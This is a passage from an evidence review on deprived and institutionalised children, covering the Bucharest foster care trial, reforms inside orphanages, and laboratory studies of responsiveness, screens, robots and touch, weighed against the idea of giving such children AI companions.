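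*Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later*, a news article by Hedrih (2026), describes an assessment of practical skills such as communication and self-care in 93 of the participants at nearly 19. The foster group performed at the level typical of age 15.2, and the care-as-usual group at the level typical of age 12.5. Foster care also seems to have made adolescents less irritable. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* (Niu, Buzzell and colleagues, 2024) reports average irritability scores at 16 of 2.6 for the foster group and 3.8 for the care-as-usual group, on a scale from 0 to 12. Adolescents who had never lived in an institution averaged 1.3.

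Foster care may also have protected children against later stress. In *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* (2019), Wade, Zeanah and colleagues counted stressful events in the children's lives at age 12, such as the death of a relative, and measured behaviour problems at 16. Children who had experienced more of these events had more behaviour problems in the care-as-usual group, but not in the foster group. However, the estimates for the two groups are imprecise and overlap, and the pattern did not appear for anxiety or depression. Rizeq and colleagues looked for the same sensitivity to stress in the Romanian adoptees and mostly did not find it, so this benefit is plausible but not established.

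Other follow-ups are less favourable. *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents* (Hare, Psouni and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 16-year-olds expected others to help when they were in trouble. Participants told stories from prompt words, for example about a maths test that had gone badly. Coders gave high scores on a seven-point scale if a parent or friend in the story noticed the problem, gave comfort and helped to solve it. The foster group averaged 3.8 and the care-as-usual group 3.6, a difference that chance could easily produce. Adolescents who had never lived in an institution averaged 4.2. The quality of care at ages 8 and 12 predicted scores better than the quality of care before age five.

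This is the Bucharest result most relevant to the hope that a rescued child will later trust people, and it suggests that one good early relationship doesn't determine whether they will. It is also mildly encouraging for older children, because their expectations still seem open to change.

One physical result went against foster care. *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* (Mens, Jopling and colleagues, 2026) found that at about 22, the foster group had a higher body mass index and larger waists than the care-as-usual group. Earlier follow-ups had found larger increases in body mass index in the foster group, but the researchers had still expected that group to have a lower overall risk of heart disease and diabetes. Rapid weight gain after early deprivation may raise that risk, so doctors should monitor these children's weight, but the result is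 hardly a reason to leave them in an institution.

### Age at placement and staying with one family

Among the foster children, those placed earlier had higher IQs on average. King and colleagues found that the link between age at placement and the combined measure of IQ, growth and brain activity was clear at 42 months, weaker at eight years and no longer detectable at 16. They caution against treating this as a reason to delay placement, because every child in the group had a foster family by 33 months. The trial therefore cannot show what happens to a child who isn't placed until age six.

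Such timing effects can be unstable, as recordings of brain activity show. The researchers used scalp electrodes to measure alpha waves, which make up a larger share of the signal as a child matures. At eight, children placed before 24 months resembled children who had always lived in families, while those placed later resembled the care-as-usual group. When Vanderwert, Zeanah and colleagues repeated the recordings at 12, age at placement no longer made a detectable difference (*Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care*, 2015). This weakened what had looked like strong evidence for a sensitive period.

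Stability became more important as the children grew up. In early and middle childhood, those who had left their original foster family did about as well as those who had stayed. By adolescence, those who had stayed scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on the combined measure and 0.25 standard deviations lower on psychiatric symptoms.

Nobody assigned children to stay or move, so this doesn't prove that moving caused the harm. Foster parents may have found it harder to keep a child with a low IQ or a violent temper. That explanation is less likely because the children who stayed and those who moved had similar IQs, growth and symptoms before the trial began, though problems could have emerged between placement and the move. It would be prudent to assume that losing a carer harms a child in care.

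### The ethics of the experiment

Researchers in Bucharest drew toddlers' names from a hat to decide which 68 of 136 would move to foster care and which would stay in institutional care. This is uncomfortable to read about, but almost no foster care was available in the city, so without the trial nearly all the children would have stayed where they were. The draw gave half of them a family and took nothing away from the rest. When there are fewer places than children, a lottery is also arguably fairer than letting officials pick the prettiest or healthiest.

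The researchers had a policy of not interfering when care-as-usual children could be adopted, return to their parents or move to government foster care. The child protection authorities made these decisions. King and colleagues state that no child stayed in an institution solely because of the study. The Romanian health ministry's Institute of Maternal and Child Health collaborated on the project, and local child protection commissions and the researchers' universities approved it.

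An obvious objection to the trial is that psychologists already had good reason to believe that institutions harm young children, so the researchers knew which group would do worse. They could reply that a sceptical official might dismiss the earlier comparisons as biased. Romania had tens of thousands of children in institutions and had to decide what to do with them. On this view, the trial was meant more to show a government that foster care could work in its own country than to discover something no psychologist suspected.

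Another objection is that the shortage of foster places depended on the project's own budget. A charity with the same money might have placed more children by skipping two decades of tests. Whether the trial was justified then depends partly on whether its results helped children outside it, which is difficult to measure. Legal guardians also had to consent for the toddlers, and an abandoned child's guardian may have little personal stake in her future.

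The defence is a convincing argument that the trial did not make the care-as-usual children worse off, but it is less conclusive on whether the researchers owed those children more. The policy of non-interference would be a sensible minimum for any experiment on children in institutions, including one with AI companions.

### Better care inside institutions

Many countries will not close their institutions soon, so it matters whether the children who remain can get better care there. The best-known attempt took place in orphanages for young children in St Petersburg. A Russian and American team trained staff to respond warmly and sensitively, and reorganised the wards so that groups were smaller and children had fewer changes of carer. *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care* (Garcia Quiroga and Hamilton-Giachritsis, 2015) reports that the children's development improved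 in many areas, including their relationships with carers.

The project compared three orphanages. The team trained the staff and reorganised the wards in one, only trained the staff in another, and changed nothing in the third. Children gained most where the team did both, and less where it only trained the staff. This makes sense, because a carer who has learned to comfort a frightened child can't build much of a relationship if she moves to another ward next month. However, no orphanage reorganised its wards without training its staff, so the project could not show what steadier staffing achieves by itself. The comparison was also small, with only three orphanages, however many children lived in them, and the team did not assign the treatments at random.

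A 1999 Romanian study by Smyke, Dumitrescu and Zeanah comes closer to isolating the effect of continuity. It compared a typical unit with a pilot unit in the same institution, where fewer adults looked after each child. Children in the typical unit had more signs of reactive attachment disorder than those in the pilot unit or living with families. Training seems to help too. In two Latin American projects, staff became warmer and more responsive after training.

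Smaller groups may not be enough. Bakermans-Kranenburg and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which children in small group homes, which charities often describe as "family-like", developed no better than children in large institutions. A home with eight children and a different adult every shift may look more like a family without giving any child a steady carer. Seeing the same two people every day might help the girl on the ward more than moving to a smaller building.

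### Coaching foster parents

Foster parents can find it hard to give sensitive care to a child who doesn't seem to want it. A toddler who has learned that nobody comes when she cries may turn away when she is hurt, and her foster mother may think the child wants to be left alone. Attachment and Biobehavioral Catch-up, an American programme, tries to correct such misunderstandings. A coach visits the home for an hour a week over ten weeks and works with parent and child together. The parent practises comforting the child even when she doesn't ask for it, and following her lead in play.

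Two systematic reviews of randomised trials share the title *Interventions for pre-school children in foster care*. The one about foster carers covers 12 trials and finds that coaching makes carers more sensitive, with the strongest evidence for Attachment and Biobehavioral Catch-up. It rates the quality of the evidence as low. The review about children's outcomes includes three small studies of Attachment and Biobehavioral Catch-up. In one, with 46 children, those whose carers had received coaching showed less avoidant behaviour a month later. In another, with 52 children, those whose carers had received the coaching understood more words two years later than those whose carers had received ten hours of a different programme. The third, with 60 children, found no difference in problem behaviour.

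The vocabulary result is interesting because the coaching was about comfort and play. A child with an attentive adult may also get more conversation. This is one reason to be careful about assigning emotional care to people and stimulation to machines.

A much larger British trial had disappointing results. Crawford, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Infant mental health services for birth and foster families*, randomly assigned 382 families in Glasgow and London, with 488 children aged five or under, to the usual social work services or to a specialist team. The team assessed the children's relationships with both their birth and foster families, offered treatment, and recommended whether each child should go home or be adopted. After two and a half years, the children's average scores for emotional and behavioural difficulties (higher is worse) were 11.5 with the specialist team and 11.1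 with the usual services.

Fewer than 70% of families received the service the trial had assigned them, partly because English courts allowed too little time for treatment. But the result was similar when the researchers estimated the effect for families who had taken part properly, so low uptake may not fully explain it. The usual services were already fairly good, and in some areas they included specialist assessments of parents.

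The care system also made it hard for children to stay in one home. In a sample of the Glasgow children, the median was three placements, and one child had nine. In the original American version of the service, foster parents could register as possible adopters, so a child who could not go home might stay with them. This wasn't possible in Glasgow or London. A better relationship with a foster parent may do little lasting good if the child then has to leave, though the trial did not test this explanation.

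### One trusted adult at a day centre

A programme in Vilnius, Lithuania, tried to give children in institutions one trusted adult without moving them to a family. *Helping Institutionalised Children through a Trusting Relationship* (Misevičė, Gervinskaitė-Paulaitienė and Lesinskienė, 2024) followed five children aged 8 to 11 for a year. The children came to a day centre for three hours after school, four or five days a week. Each had an "own person", a social worker who looked after only two children. The child and social worker set goals together, such as making a book about the child's life. The children also had weekly psychotherapy and either art or music therapy.

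After a year, all five had better mental health, and carers described them as less anxious and less prone to outbursts. Two of them changed category in an interview about attachment. The study had no comparison group, and the children's lives were changing in other ways. One boy was getting to know his future foster parents and told the interviewer, "I will have parents now." Another child was preparing to return to his biological parents. Such events very likely affect how a child talks about the people he relies on.

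The other three children each had a relationship with a temporary foster family that broke down. Misevičė and colleagues conclude that before adults begin a relationship with a child like this, they should assess whether it can last. The advice seems as relevant to someone who donates a talking toy that depends on a subscription. The centre had more staff than children, which shows how much human time went into giving each child one dependable relationship for a few hours a day.

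### Institutions where children did no worse

The Positive Outcomes for Orphans study is the most important challenge to the view that institutions are always worse. Kathryn Whetten and her colleagues compared orphaned and abandoned children in institutions with others living in the community in Cambodia, Ethiopia, India, Kenya and Tanzania. Those in institutions were no worse off in health, growth, or emotional and cognitive functioning. The researchers sampled institutions across all five countries, so the result does not come from a handful of unusually good homes.

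Age at entry may explain much of the difference from the Bucharest results. The children were between 6 and 12 when the study began, and many had lived with a family before they entered an institution, whereas the Bucharest children had entered at or soon after birth. Since institutions seem to harm cognition most in very young children, a study of schoolchildren should find less harm.

The quality of the alternative matters as well, because the word "family" covers very different situations. The children in the community had also lost parents or been abandoned, and many lived in very poor households, sometimes with relatives who could barely feed them. An institution with regular meals and a school could easily be better than such a household. The Bucharest foster parents, by contrast, had passed a screening, received a salary and could call on a social worker.

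Selection could also bias the comparison in either direction. An institution might refuse severely disabled children, or take in the children relatives found hardest to manage. Health and test scores may miss the problems that follow early neglect, such as a child walking off with a stranger.

These replies limit the finding but don't refute it. For a school-age child in a poor country, a decent institution may be better than the family that would otherwise take her in, though the study gives no such evidence for babies. An AI companion in a decent institution would supplement tolerable care, which is a more promising use than making up for a lack of it.

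### How firm the evidence is

Much of the confidence in foster care rests on the 136 children from Bucharest. Dozens of papers describe them at different ages, but measuring the same children again does not replicate the trial. If random assignment happened to put more resilient children in the foster group, every follow-up would have the same bias. The groups had similar measured IQ and growth at the start, so a serious imbalance is unlikely.

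Little of the other recent research is of the same quality. Of the 161 studies that Bakermans-Kranenburg and colleagues reviewed, 90 were qualitative, 133 recruited whoever was convenient to reach, and 40 had fewer than 20 participants. Only six focused on children up to age six, although half the studies gave too little information about age to tell. Replications were "virtually absent". Yet 125 of the studies recommended policy changes.

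Some non-randomised studies have found results similar to those of the Bucharest trial. Kliewer-Neumann, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children*, followed 55 German children, aged one to six, through their first year with a new foster family. Their symptoms of both attachment disorders fell within six months, and they became more securely attached. The study had no comparison group, so some of the children might have improved anyway, but they improved about as quickly as the children placed in foster care in Romania.

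The case for families draws on trials, the studies of adopted children, and the principle that a child has a right to family life. The evidence is strong enough to prefer a good, stable family for an infant, but much weaker on which kind of support works best, for which children, and at what cost.

If a director says that more human care is unaffordable and a machine is the only option left, the claim needs checking locally, because an institution may cost more than family care in some places. Bakermans-Kranenburg and colleagues cite 2005 estimates for Eastern Europe in which foster care cost between a fifth and a third as much as a state institution, and support for a child's own family about an eighth. They consider these figures outdated. Later calculations from Kenya found family care less cost-effective than institutional care, but relied on a short depression questionnaire that nobody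 had validated there.

### What successful carers provided, and what a device could provide

Foster care in Bucharest gave each child a particular caregiver, continuity, physical care and commitment. The St Petersburg orphanages provided less of each, but more than they had before. No trial has varied these ingredients one at a time, so we can judge only roughly which of them a device could replace.

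It would be easier to give every child on a ward her own AI bear, with its own name and a memory of what she has told it, than her own member of staff. But each child in these programmes had a particular adult who could notice a rash, argue with a doctor or take her to the park. The bear could provide only the talk in that relationship, and a two-year-old can use very little of it.

A device's most credible advantage is continuity. A toy could stay with a child through many placements, which no carer can do. An ordinary stuffed rabbit could too, and it wouldn't depend on a company staying in business. A talking toy would need to keep the same voice and memory for years, and each new carer would have to keep it charged and connected.

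Part of the benefit of joining a family comes from physical care, which no AI companion on sale can provide. Leroy, Angel and Frongillo (2025), in *Adoption or Placement in Foster Care and Catch-up in Linear Growth*, combined nine studies of 485 children who joined adoptive or foster families before the age of five. The children started out an average of 3.9 cm too short and made up 77% of the difference. In the studies that also tested development, the developmental deficit shrank by an average of 46%. Height recovers more fully than development even when all of a child's care improves at once, so a well-fed child who is growing normally may still need a great deal from other people.

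Commitment is the hardest part of good foster care for an AI companion to imitate. King and colleagues contrast the Bucharest approach with American foster care, which they say emphasises only practical needs. A committed foster parent keeps a child through tantrums, illness and years of slow progress, and makes sacrifices to do so. A companion can be programmed to say "I will always be here", but whether it can keep that promise depends on the manufacturer's finances. Nobody has tested whether foster parents' commitment caused the benefits in Bucharest, or whether young children would notice its absence in a machine.

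To investigate why foster care raised IQ, Humphreys and colleagues calculated how much of the nine-point gain each of the trial's other effects could account for. The quality of early caregiving accounted for 49% and attachment security for 71%. The shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap. Height, weight, head size, motor development and reactions to stress did not explain the gain.

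This suggests that the relationship mattered, but the trial randomised only who was placed in foster care, not how warm the family was or whether the child became securely attached. A bright, responsive toddler may bring out better care and also score higher at 18. The caregiving quality score also averaged sensitivity and warmth with how much the adult stimulated the child's development. A talking toy might supply some stimulation, so it would be useful to know how much of the benefit came from that. Humphreys and colleagues suspect that the emotional side mattered more, because attachment security was the only one of their alternative explanations that the data supported. They could not rule out better food, schools or neighbourhoods.

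To measure the effect of each part of an intervention, researchers would have to assign the parts separately. A trial in Azerbaijan is doing this with children who have returned to their families from institutions. According to its protocol, *Optimizing Multicomponent Interventions to Improve Child Mental Health Following Reintegration From Institutions*, it has recruited 439 children aged 7 to 12 and is testing family strengthening, therapy for trauma and economic help. Each family is offered one of the eight possible combinations, including none or all three. Each kind of help therefore goes to about half the children, and the researchers can estimate its effect by comparing them with the other half. The children in the trial already have families, so it will not show which parts of a carer's work a child without a family needs most.

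## Laboratory experiments on responsive people, screens and machines

In a laboratory, researchers can change one part of a child's experience for a few minutes, whereas joining a family changes almost all of it. They have asked mothers to stop reacting to their infants, played infants recordings of their own mothers, and replaced people with screens and robots. The results bear on the second premise of the "better than nothing" argument, that some of the harm of deprivation comes from a lack of prompt, warm responses, which a machine could supply. An AI companion could provide much of what a caregiver does if contingent responses alone produce most of the benefit, but far less if they help only when they come from a person or are combined with touch.

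### The still-face experiment

Edward Tronick, an American psychologist, devised the best-known of these experiments with his colleagues in the 1970s. *Intersubjectivity* describes a common version.

1. The mother sits facing her infant and plays as usual for two minutes.
2. At a signal she makes her face expressionless and keeps it that way for two minutes, whatever the infant does.
3. At a second signal she starts responding again.

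When their mother holds a still face and stops responding, infants usually try at first to win her back by smiling, gesturing and babbling. When this fails, they become distressed, look away or even arch their backs. Most cheer up once she responds again, though often warily, and *Neonates' responses to repeated exposure to a still face* reports that the distress and averted gaze can continue after the still face ends. According to *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, the reaction appears reliably from two months of age.

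Infants' responses to the still-face experiment vary more than the standard description suggests. In a recent smartphone adaptation, described in *The association of maternal-infant interactive behavior, dyadic frontal alpha asymmetry*, 68% of infants showed the expected fall in positive emotion, but only 53% showed the expected rise in negative emotion. In *Behavioral and facial thermal variations in 3-to 4-month-old infants*, Aureli, Grazia and colleagues (2015) used a still face lasting one minute with twelve infants. The infants engaged less with their mothers and more with their surroundings, without obviously getting upset.

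Young infants therefore expect a response and notice when it stops. But the mother withdraws her expression, voice and touch together, so the infant might be missing any of them. An AI toy that loses its internet connection in mid-conversation behaves rather like the mother with a still face, and a child used to its answers might find the silence upsetting.

### Mothers live and on replay

In a later experiment, in 1985, Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen changed only the timing of the mother's behavior. They put mothers and infants aged 6 to 12 weeks in separate rooms, where each pair could see and hear each other over closed-circuit television. After some live contact, the infant saw a recording of the mother from earlier in the session. She smiled and talked as warmly as before, but no longer in response to the infant. The infants became upset during the replay and re-engaged when live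 contact returned.

Other researchers have had mixed success in repeating this. In 1998 Philippe Rochat and his colleagues found no reliable sign that two-month-olds could tell a live mother from a replayed one. A year later Jacqueline Nadel's group switched from live to replay and back again without a break. Infants of about the same age lost interest during the replay and recovered afterwards, which tiredness would not explain. All these samples were small, so it is uncertain how early infants become sensitive to timing.

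The evidence is better for older infants. *Let's Chat* (Troseth, Strouse and colleagues, 2018) reviews studies in which infants from about six months old noticed that a person on television was not responding to them. In several of the studies, infants who had first watched an unresponsive recording also reacted less when someone then tried to interact with them over live video, apparently because they had learned not to expect a response from the screen. An infant might learn the same about a talking bear that often mishears her.

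The timing of adults' responses can also affect the sounds infants make. Kuhl (2007), in *Is speech learning 'gated' by the social brain?*, describes an experiment by Goldstein, King and West in which half the mothers smiled at their infants, moved closer and touched them immediately after each babble. The other mothers did the same things, but on a schedule copied from the first group. Infants whose mothers responded to their own babbling made more sounds, and more speech-like ones.

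Both groups received the same amount of warmth, so the result is strong evidence that contingency itself has an effect. Still, the responses were a smile, an approach and a touch from the infant's own mother. A machine could easily match the timing, but a well-timed synthetic voice might not have the same effect.

### Live and recorded Mandarin

Young infants can tell apart speech sounds from any language, but between 6 and 12 months they get worse at distinguishing sounds that their own language does not use. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, tested whether five hours of a foreign language could reverse this decline. They randomly assigned 32 American nine-month-olds to 12 25-minute sessions in which speakers of either Mandarin or English read to them and played with toys. They then tested whether the infants turned their heads when one Mandarin consonant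 changed to another.

Infants who had heard Mandarin scored 65.7%, compared with 56.7% for those who had heard English (guessing would give 50%). The difference is large (Hedges' g of about 1.1), and the Mandarin group did about as well as infants growing up in Taiwan. In a second experiment, another 32 infants watched or listened to recordings of the same Mandarin speakers. They heard about 50% more syllables but showed no learning on the test.

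Kuhl and her colleagues' comparison of live and recorded speakers has weaknesses, though people often cite it as proof that infants need a live person to learn language. They tested live and recorded speakers in separate experiments, so they did not randomly assign infants to one or the other. Only 21 of the 32 infants completed the first experiment, compared with 28 in the second. The infants also paid more attention to a live speaker (an average rating of 3.5 out of 5) than to the video (2.8) or the sound recording (1.5). A recording lacks both a person's presence and a person's responses, and the experiments cannot separate the effects of the two.

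Kuhl's "social gate" hypothesis is that infants learn the sounds of a language from ordinary speech only when the social part of the brain is engaged. This would keep them from wasting effort on irrelevant noises. Kuhl suggests two ways another person's presence might enable this learning. It may make infants more alert, since those in the live sessions watched the door and were excited when their tutor came in. It also gives them information, because they can follow a speaker's gaze to the toy she is naming.

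The hypothesis does not specify what counts as company. Kuhl asked whether infants could learn from live interactive television or from a "socially interactive robot", and thought that experiments were needed to find out. Research on songbirds gives some reason to take the possibility seriously. Young zebra finches normally need contact with an adult to learn its song, but they can learn from a recording, without another bird, if they control the playback by pressing a key.

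Another infant's presence may also be enough to help infants learn from a screen. UConn Today's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (2018) describes an experiment by Lytle, Garcia-Sierra and Kuhl in which nine-month-olds learned Mandarin sounds better from touch-screen videos when another infant was with them. The girl on the ward has fourteen potential partners. If a device can teach the toddlers anything, sharing one might work better than putting one in each cot, and sharing would also keep them in each other's company.

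### Learning words over video chat

Video chat lets researchers study responsiveness separately from physical presence. *Responsive Interactions Key to Toddlers' Ability to Learn Language* (2013), a press release from the Society for Research in Child Development, describes an experiment in which Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff randomly assigned 36 two-year-olds to learn new verbs from a person in the room, a person on video chat, or a recording of someone teaching a different child.

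*Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* describes an experiment in which children were taught four invented verbs in person, over video chat or through a recording. The experimenter used each verb in sentences like "I'm meeping this toy", where "meeping" meant a turning action. The children then watched two clips side by side while a voice asked them to find the meeping. Those taught in person or over video chat picked the right action, but those who had watched the recording did not. In this experiment, children could learn the verbs from a person on a screen if that person responded to them.

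Younger children get less from video chat. Myers, LeWitt and colleagues gave children aged 12 to 25 months a week of either live FaceTime calls or recordings, in which the same partner taught them words and actions. According to a summary by Zero to Three, an American early-childhood organisation, those aged 12 to 16 months learned nothing from either and did not recognise the partner afterwards. Only older toddlers benefited from the live calls.

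Infants do pay attention to people on screens, so inattention does not explain this result. *In the Living Room and Across the Screen* cites a study in which infants aged 6 to 12 months played peek-a-boo with their mothers, and smiled and looked at them as often over video chat as in person. These infants already knew the person on the screen, whereas the children in the FaceTime study had to get to know a stranger. Infants can apparently enjoy a familiar relationship through a screen at a younger age than they can start a new one that way.

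Troseth and colleagues ran a larger test with less encouraging results. They tried to teach 176 toddlers a made-up word, "modi", for an object hidden in a bucket, while another object stood in plain view. To learn the word, a child had to notice where the speaker was looking. The speaker was either in the room or on video, and either responded to the child or ignored them. The table shows how often the toddlers chose the right object in four attempts, where guessing would average 2. An asterisk marks scores reliably above chance.

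| Speaker | 24 months | 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| In the room, responsive | 2.64* | 3.09* |
| In the room, unresponsive | 1.95 | 2.95* |
| On live video, responsive | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| On recorded video | 2.18 | 2.00 |

Neither age group reliably learned from the responsive speaker on video, but the older toddlers learned from someone who was present even when she ignored them. This suggests that presence matters more than responsiveness, the opposite of what the verb experiment implied. But each score comes from only 22 children. The four scores for the younger toddlers do not differ reliably from one another, and a modest benefit of responsive video at 30 months could easily have gone undetected.

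Troseth and colleagues think the results conflict mainly because the children were prepared differently. In the successful experiments, the person on the screen first played with the child, used the child's name or chatted with a parent. Toddlers in other studies learned more from video chat when an adult sat beside them and showed them how to respond. The new word was also harder to learn in Troseth and colleagues' study, since the toddlers heard it fewer times and had to apply what they saw on a flat screen to real objects. Few families used video chat when the data were collected, so today's toddlers might do better.

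Responsiveness becomes less important with age, at least for stories. *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading* compared a reader in the room, a reader on video chat and a recorded reader who behaved as if the children could answer. Preschoolers learned about equally from all three. An institution that wants to improve four-year-olds' vocabulary might therefore get much of the benefit of a chatbot from good recordings.

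In all of these screen experiments, a person at the other end saw the child, understood what she was doing and chose what to say. The experiments show that a screen can transmit some of what people provide. That is good evidence for letting an institutionalised child talk to a distant relative or a future foster parent, but much weaker evidence that a language model could take that person's place.

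### Robots with infants and toddlers

Infants sometimes treat a robot as a social partner, particularly if they have seen an adult do so. In a 2010 experiment by Andrew Meltzoff's group, 18-month-olds watched a small humanoid robot play an imitation game with an experimenter. When the robot later turned its head towards an object, 13 of the 16 infants looked where it was facing, compared with 3 of 16 in a group that had not seen the game. If staff on a ward chat with a talking bear, the toddlers may learn to treat it as a social partner too.

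In *The understanding of congruent and incongruent referential gaze in 17-month-old infants*, 32 infants watched videos of a person or a robot acting on an object while looking either at it or away from it. The infants looked at both faces, but the person's gaze directed their attention to the object more than the robot's did. A 2024 review, *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development*, concludes that infants attend to robots and can learn from them in several situations, but warns that there are few studies and that results at one age may not apply to another.

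The longest experiment used QRIO, the humanoid robot that toddlers hugged and looked after. Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan (2007), in *Socialization between toddlers and robots at an early childhood education center*, brought it to a Californian day-care classroom of about twelve children for 45 sessions, averaging 50 minutes each. Observers who did not know the study's purpose watched videos of 15 sessions and rated how well the children and the robot interacted.

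At first the robot QRIO seemed unresponsive. Its operator would make it wave at a child, but the child had gone by the time the arm moved. From the eleventh session the robot giggled as soon as someone touched its head, and Tanaka and colleagues regard this as the breakthrough. The giggle required no understanding of the child, but it had to be immediate. This may be a problem for toys that send a toddler's speech to an online model and wait for the reply.

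Ratings rose over the first 27 sessions. They fell sharply when the researchers made the robot predictable, for example by having it dance to the same song twenty times in a row, and recovered when they restored its full range of behaviour. So holding the children's interest took variety as well as contingency. However, the study had no comparison classroom, and ratings were already rising before the giggle, so the giggle's exact contribution is unclear.

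The toddlers' kindness to QRIO also came partly from their teachers. Some children cried when the robot fell over, and the researchers advised the teachers to tell them not to worry because it could protect itself. The teachers instead taught the children to be careful with it, so that they would not learn to push each other. A month later the children were helping it up. They also covered it with a blanket and said "night-night" when its battery ran low.

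Tanaka and colleagues conclude that the children formed a long-term bond with QRIO and treated it more like a peer than a toy. Their best evidence is that the toddlers gradually began to touch it in the same places as they touched each other, mostly on the hands and arms. Tanaka also worked for Sony, which built the robot. Even if the conclusion is right, a peer has a different role from an attachment figure. A teacher was in the room whenever a child was, so no child had to rely on the robot for comfort.

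### Reading and talking with a machine

Older children can learn from a machine that holds a conversation. In an experiment published in 2022, Ying Xu and colleagues randomly assigned 117 children aged three to six to hear a story from an adult or a smart speaker, with or without questions during the story. The questions improved the children's understanding about as much when the speaker asked them as when an adult did. This is better evidence for AI companions than the video-chat studies, because no person was composing the speaker's replies.

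The speaker asked questions that the researchers had prepared. Current language models can follow up on any answer a child gives, which should make them more engaging, but they may also go off topic or say something unsuitable. The trial therefore supports a carefully designed reading partner more than an open-ended companion. It measured how well the children understood one story, so it provides little evidence about their language months later.

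A machine may also be a less intimidating listener. On a University of Chicago podcast, Dana Suskind, the surgeon who warned about AI companions, described a randomised study by her colleague Sarah Sebo. Children who read aloud to a robot showed fewer physical signs of stress than those who read to a person. Suskind thinks reading to a robot might help some struggling readers for a limited time, provided they still learn to read to people.

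The robot in the reading study may have removed a source of stress rather than comforted the children. An adult listener can be disappointed in a child, so reading to an adult is stressful in a way that reading to a robot is not. A child who is frightened by something else needs a companion that can reduce her fear, and the study did not test whether a robot can do that.

### Touch and the calming of stress

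Touch can soften the effect of a still face. In the early 1990s, Dale Stack and Darwin Muir asked mothers to keep touching their infants while holding their own faces expressionless. The infants smiled more and fretted less than in the usual version. In 2010, Ruth Feldman's group measured cortisol, a hormone that rises under stress, in 53 infants. Cortisol rose more in infants whose mothers did not touch them during the still face. After the mothers began responding again, it kept rising in those infants but fell in the ones who had been touched.

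These mothers neither talked nor responded with their faces, yet they still helped their infants cope to some extent. A voice-only device is nearly the reverse, since it can talk to a child but cannot touch her. A plush toy adds something soft to hold, as the cloth mothers did for infant monkeys, but it cannot stroke a child or pick her up.

Responsiveness calms infants as well. In 1992 Megan Gunnar and her colleagues separated nine-month-olds from their mothers for half an hour and left them with a babysitter. The infants' cortisol rose less if the babysitter was warm and playful than if she kept busy and attended to them only when they were upset. She was a stranger, so infants can evidently get some relief from someone they are not attached to. But she could also hold them, and the study did not separate the effect of holding from the effect of play and talk.

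For older children, a mother's voice can sometimes be enough to relieve stress. In 2010, Leslie Seltzer, Toni Ziegler and Seth Pollak put 61 girls aged 7 to 12 through a stressful public-speaking task. Afterwards, some girls talked with their mothers in person and were hugged, some spoke to their mothers by telephone, and others watched a film. The telephone calls lowered the girls' cortisol and raised their oxytocin, a hormone associated with social bonds, much as contact in person did. In a later study, text messages from mothers did not have this effect.

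This is the best evidence here that a voice alone might calm a child. But the voice belonged to a mother who had comforted her daughter in person for years, and it may have calmed the girl by reminding her of that comfort. A synthetic voice has no such history with a child in an institution. There is better evidence for helping that child with a phone call from someone she already trusts than with a conversation with an AI companion.

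### Suskind's argument about the social gate

Suskind's book *Human Raised* (2026) applies Kuhl's hypothesis to AI. Television could entertain infants, but it could do little to shape how their brains developed because it was unresponsive. AI systems can make eye contact, take turns and react to feelings. In *A Smarter Way to Think About AI and Kids*, Suskind writes that they have learned the "passcodes" to the social gate. If so, they can teach young children in a way that earlier media could not, which also means they can teach them the wrong things.

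In support, Suskind cites research in which infants of six to eight months showed similar bodily responses to robots and to people. In another experiment, two-year-olds copied what a robot had tried and failed to do, but only if it had first made eye contact. Earlier work that Kuhl mentions had found that infants would do this for people but not for machines, so a few social cues seem to have made the difference.

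Suskind's main fear is what she calls "artificial attachment". A child who gets used to endlessly patient machines may expect the same patience from people and find them disappointing. She argues that children need misunderstandings that people then put right. On the podcast she described Arthur, a boy who cannot speak. His mother kept failing to understand that he wanted water, so he invented a way of clearing his throat to ask for it. He would have had no reason to invent this signal if a machine had correctly guessed what he wanted every time.

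Some independent evidence suggests that more responsiveness is not always better. In 2001 Joseph Jaffe, Beatrice Beebe and colleagues reported that four-month-olds whose vocal rhythms were moderately coordinated with their mothers' were the most likely to be securely attached at 12 months. Very close coordination predicted insecurity. But anxious mothers may follow their infants unusually closely, so the coordination may not have caused the insecurity. No one has shown that a responsive machine causes insecurity either.

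Parts of the argument go further than the evidence. Support for the gate hypothesis comes largely from tests of whether small groups of infants could distinguish two Mandarin consonants. Troseth and colleagues point out that *Sesame Street*, which cannot respond to viewers, improved preschoolers' vocabularies, so unresponsive media can teach at least older children. Following a robot's gaze or copying its actions also falls well short of learning a language from it, let alone forming expectations about all later relationships. AI may well open the gate, but experiments so far have shown it doing so only to a limited extent.

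The argument also applies differently to children who get little human attention. NPR reports that Suskind draws an analogy with one of the first infant formulas, which the chemist Justus von Liebig developed in the 19th century. A French physician gave it to four newborns, and all of them died within days. Their deaths are a good reason to test a substitute before selling it. But later formulas became safe, and they now keep babies without access to breast milk alive. For a deprived child, the substitute should be compared with very little care of any kind.

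Suskind recognizes that children with the fewest alternatives are the most likely to get substitutes. Axios' *Human attention is childhood's next digital divide* (2026) reports her warning that human attention could become a privilege for some children while AI increasingly teaches and entertains others. She advises keeping AI that interacts directly with children out of their first three to five years, which is easiest for families with time and money. On a ward, following this advice would protect toddlers from an untested product but would not by itself bring anyone to talk to them.

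### From the laboratory to the ward

The children in these experiments mostly had attentive parents who brought them in. Kuhl and her colleagues accepted only healthy infants born at full term, and most of the toddlers in the "modi" experiment came from middle-class or wealthier homes. Their history of care affects how they respond. An infant protests at a still face because she has learned to expect a response from people. An infant whose cries have rarely brought anyone may not have that expectation, and might ignore a responsive machine. She might just as easily seize on it, because responses are so scarce.

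Deprivation also delays development, so we can't assume that the age limits from these studies apply to children in institutions. If video chat helps most children from about 17 months, a child in an institution may be considerably older before she benefits.

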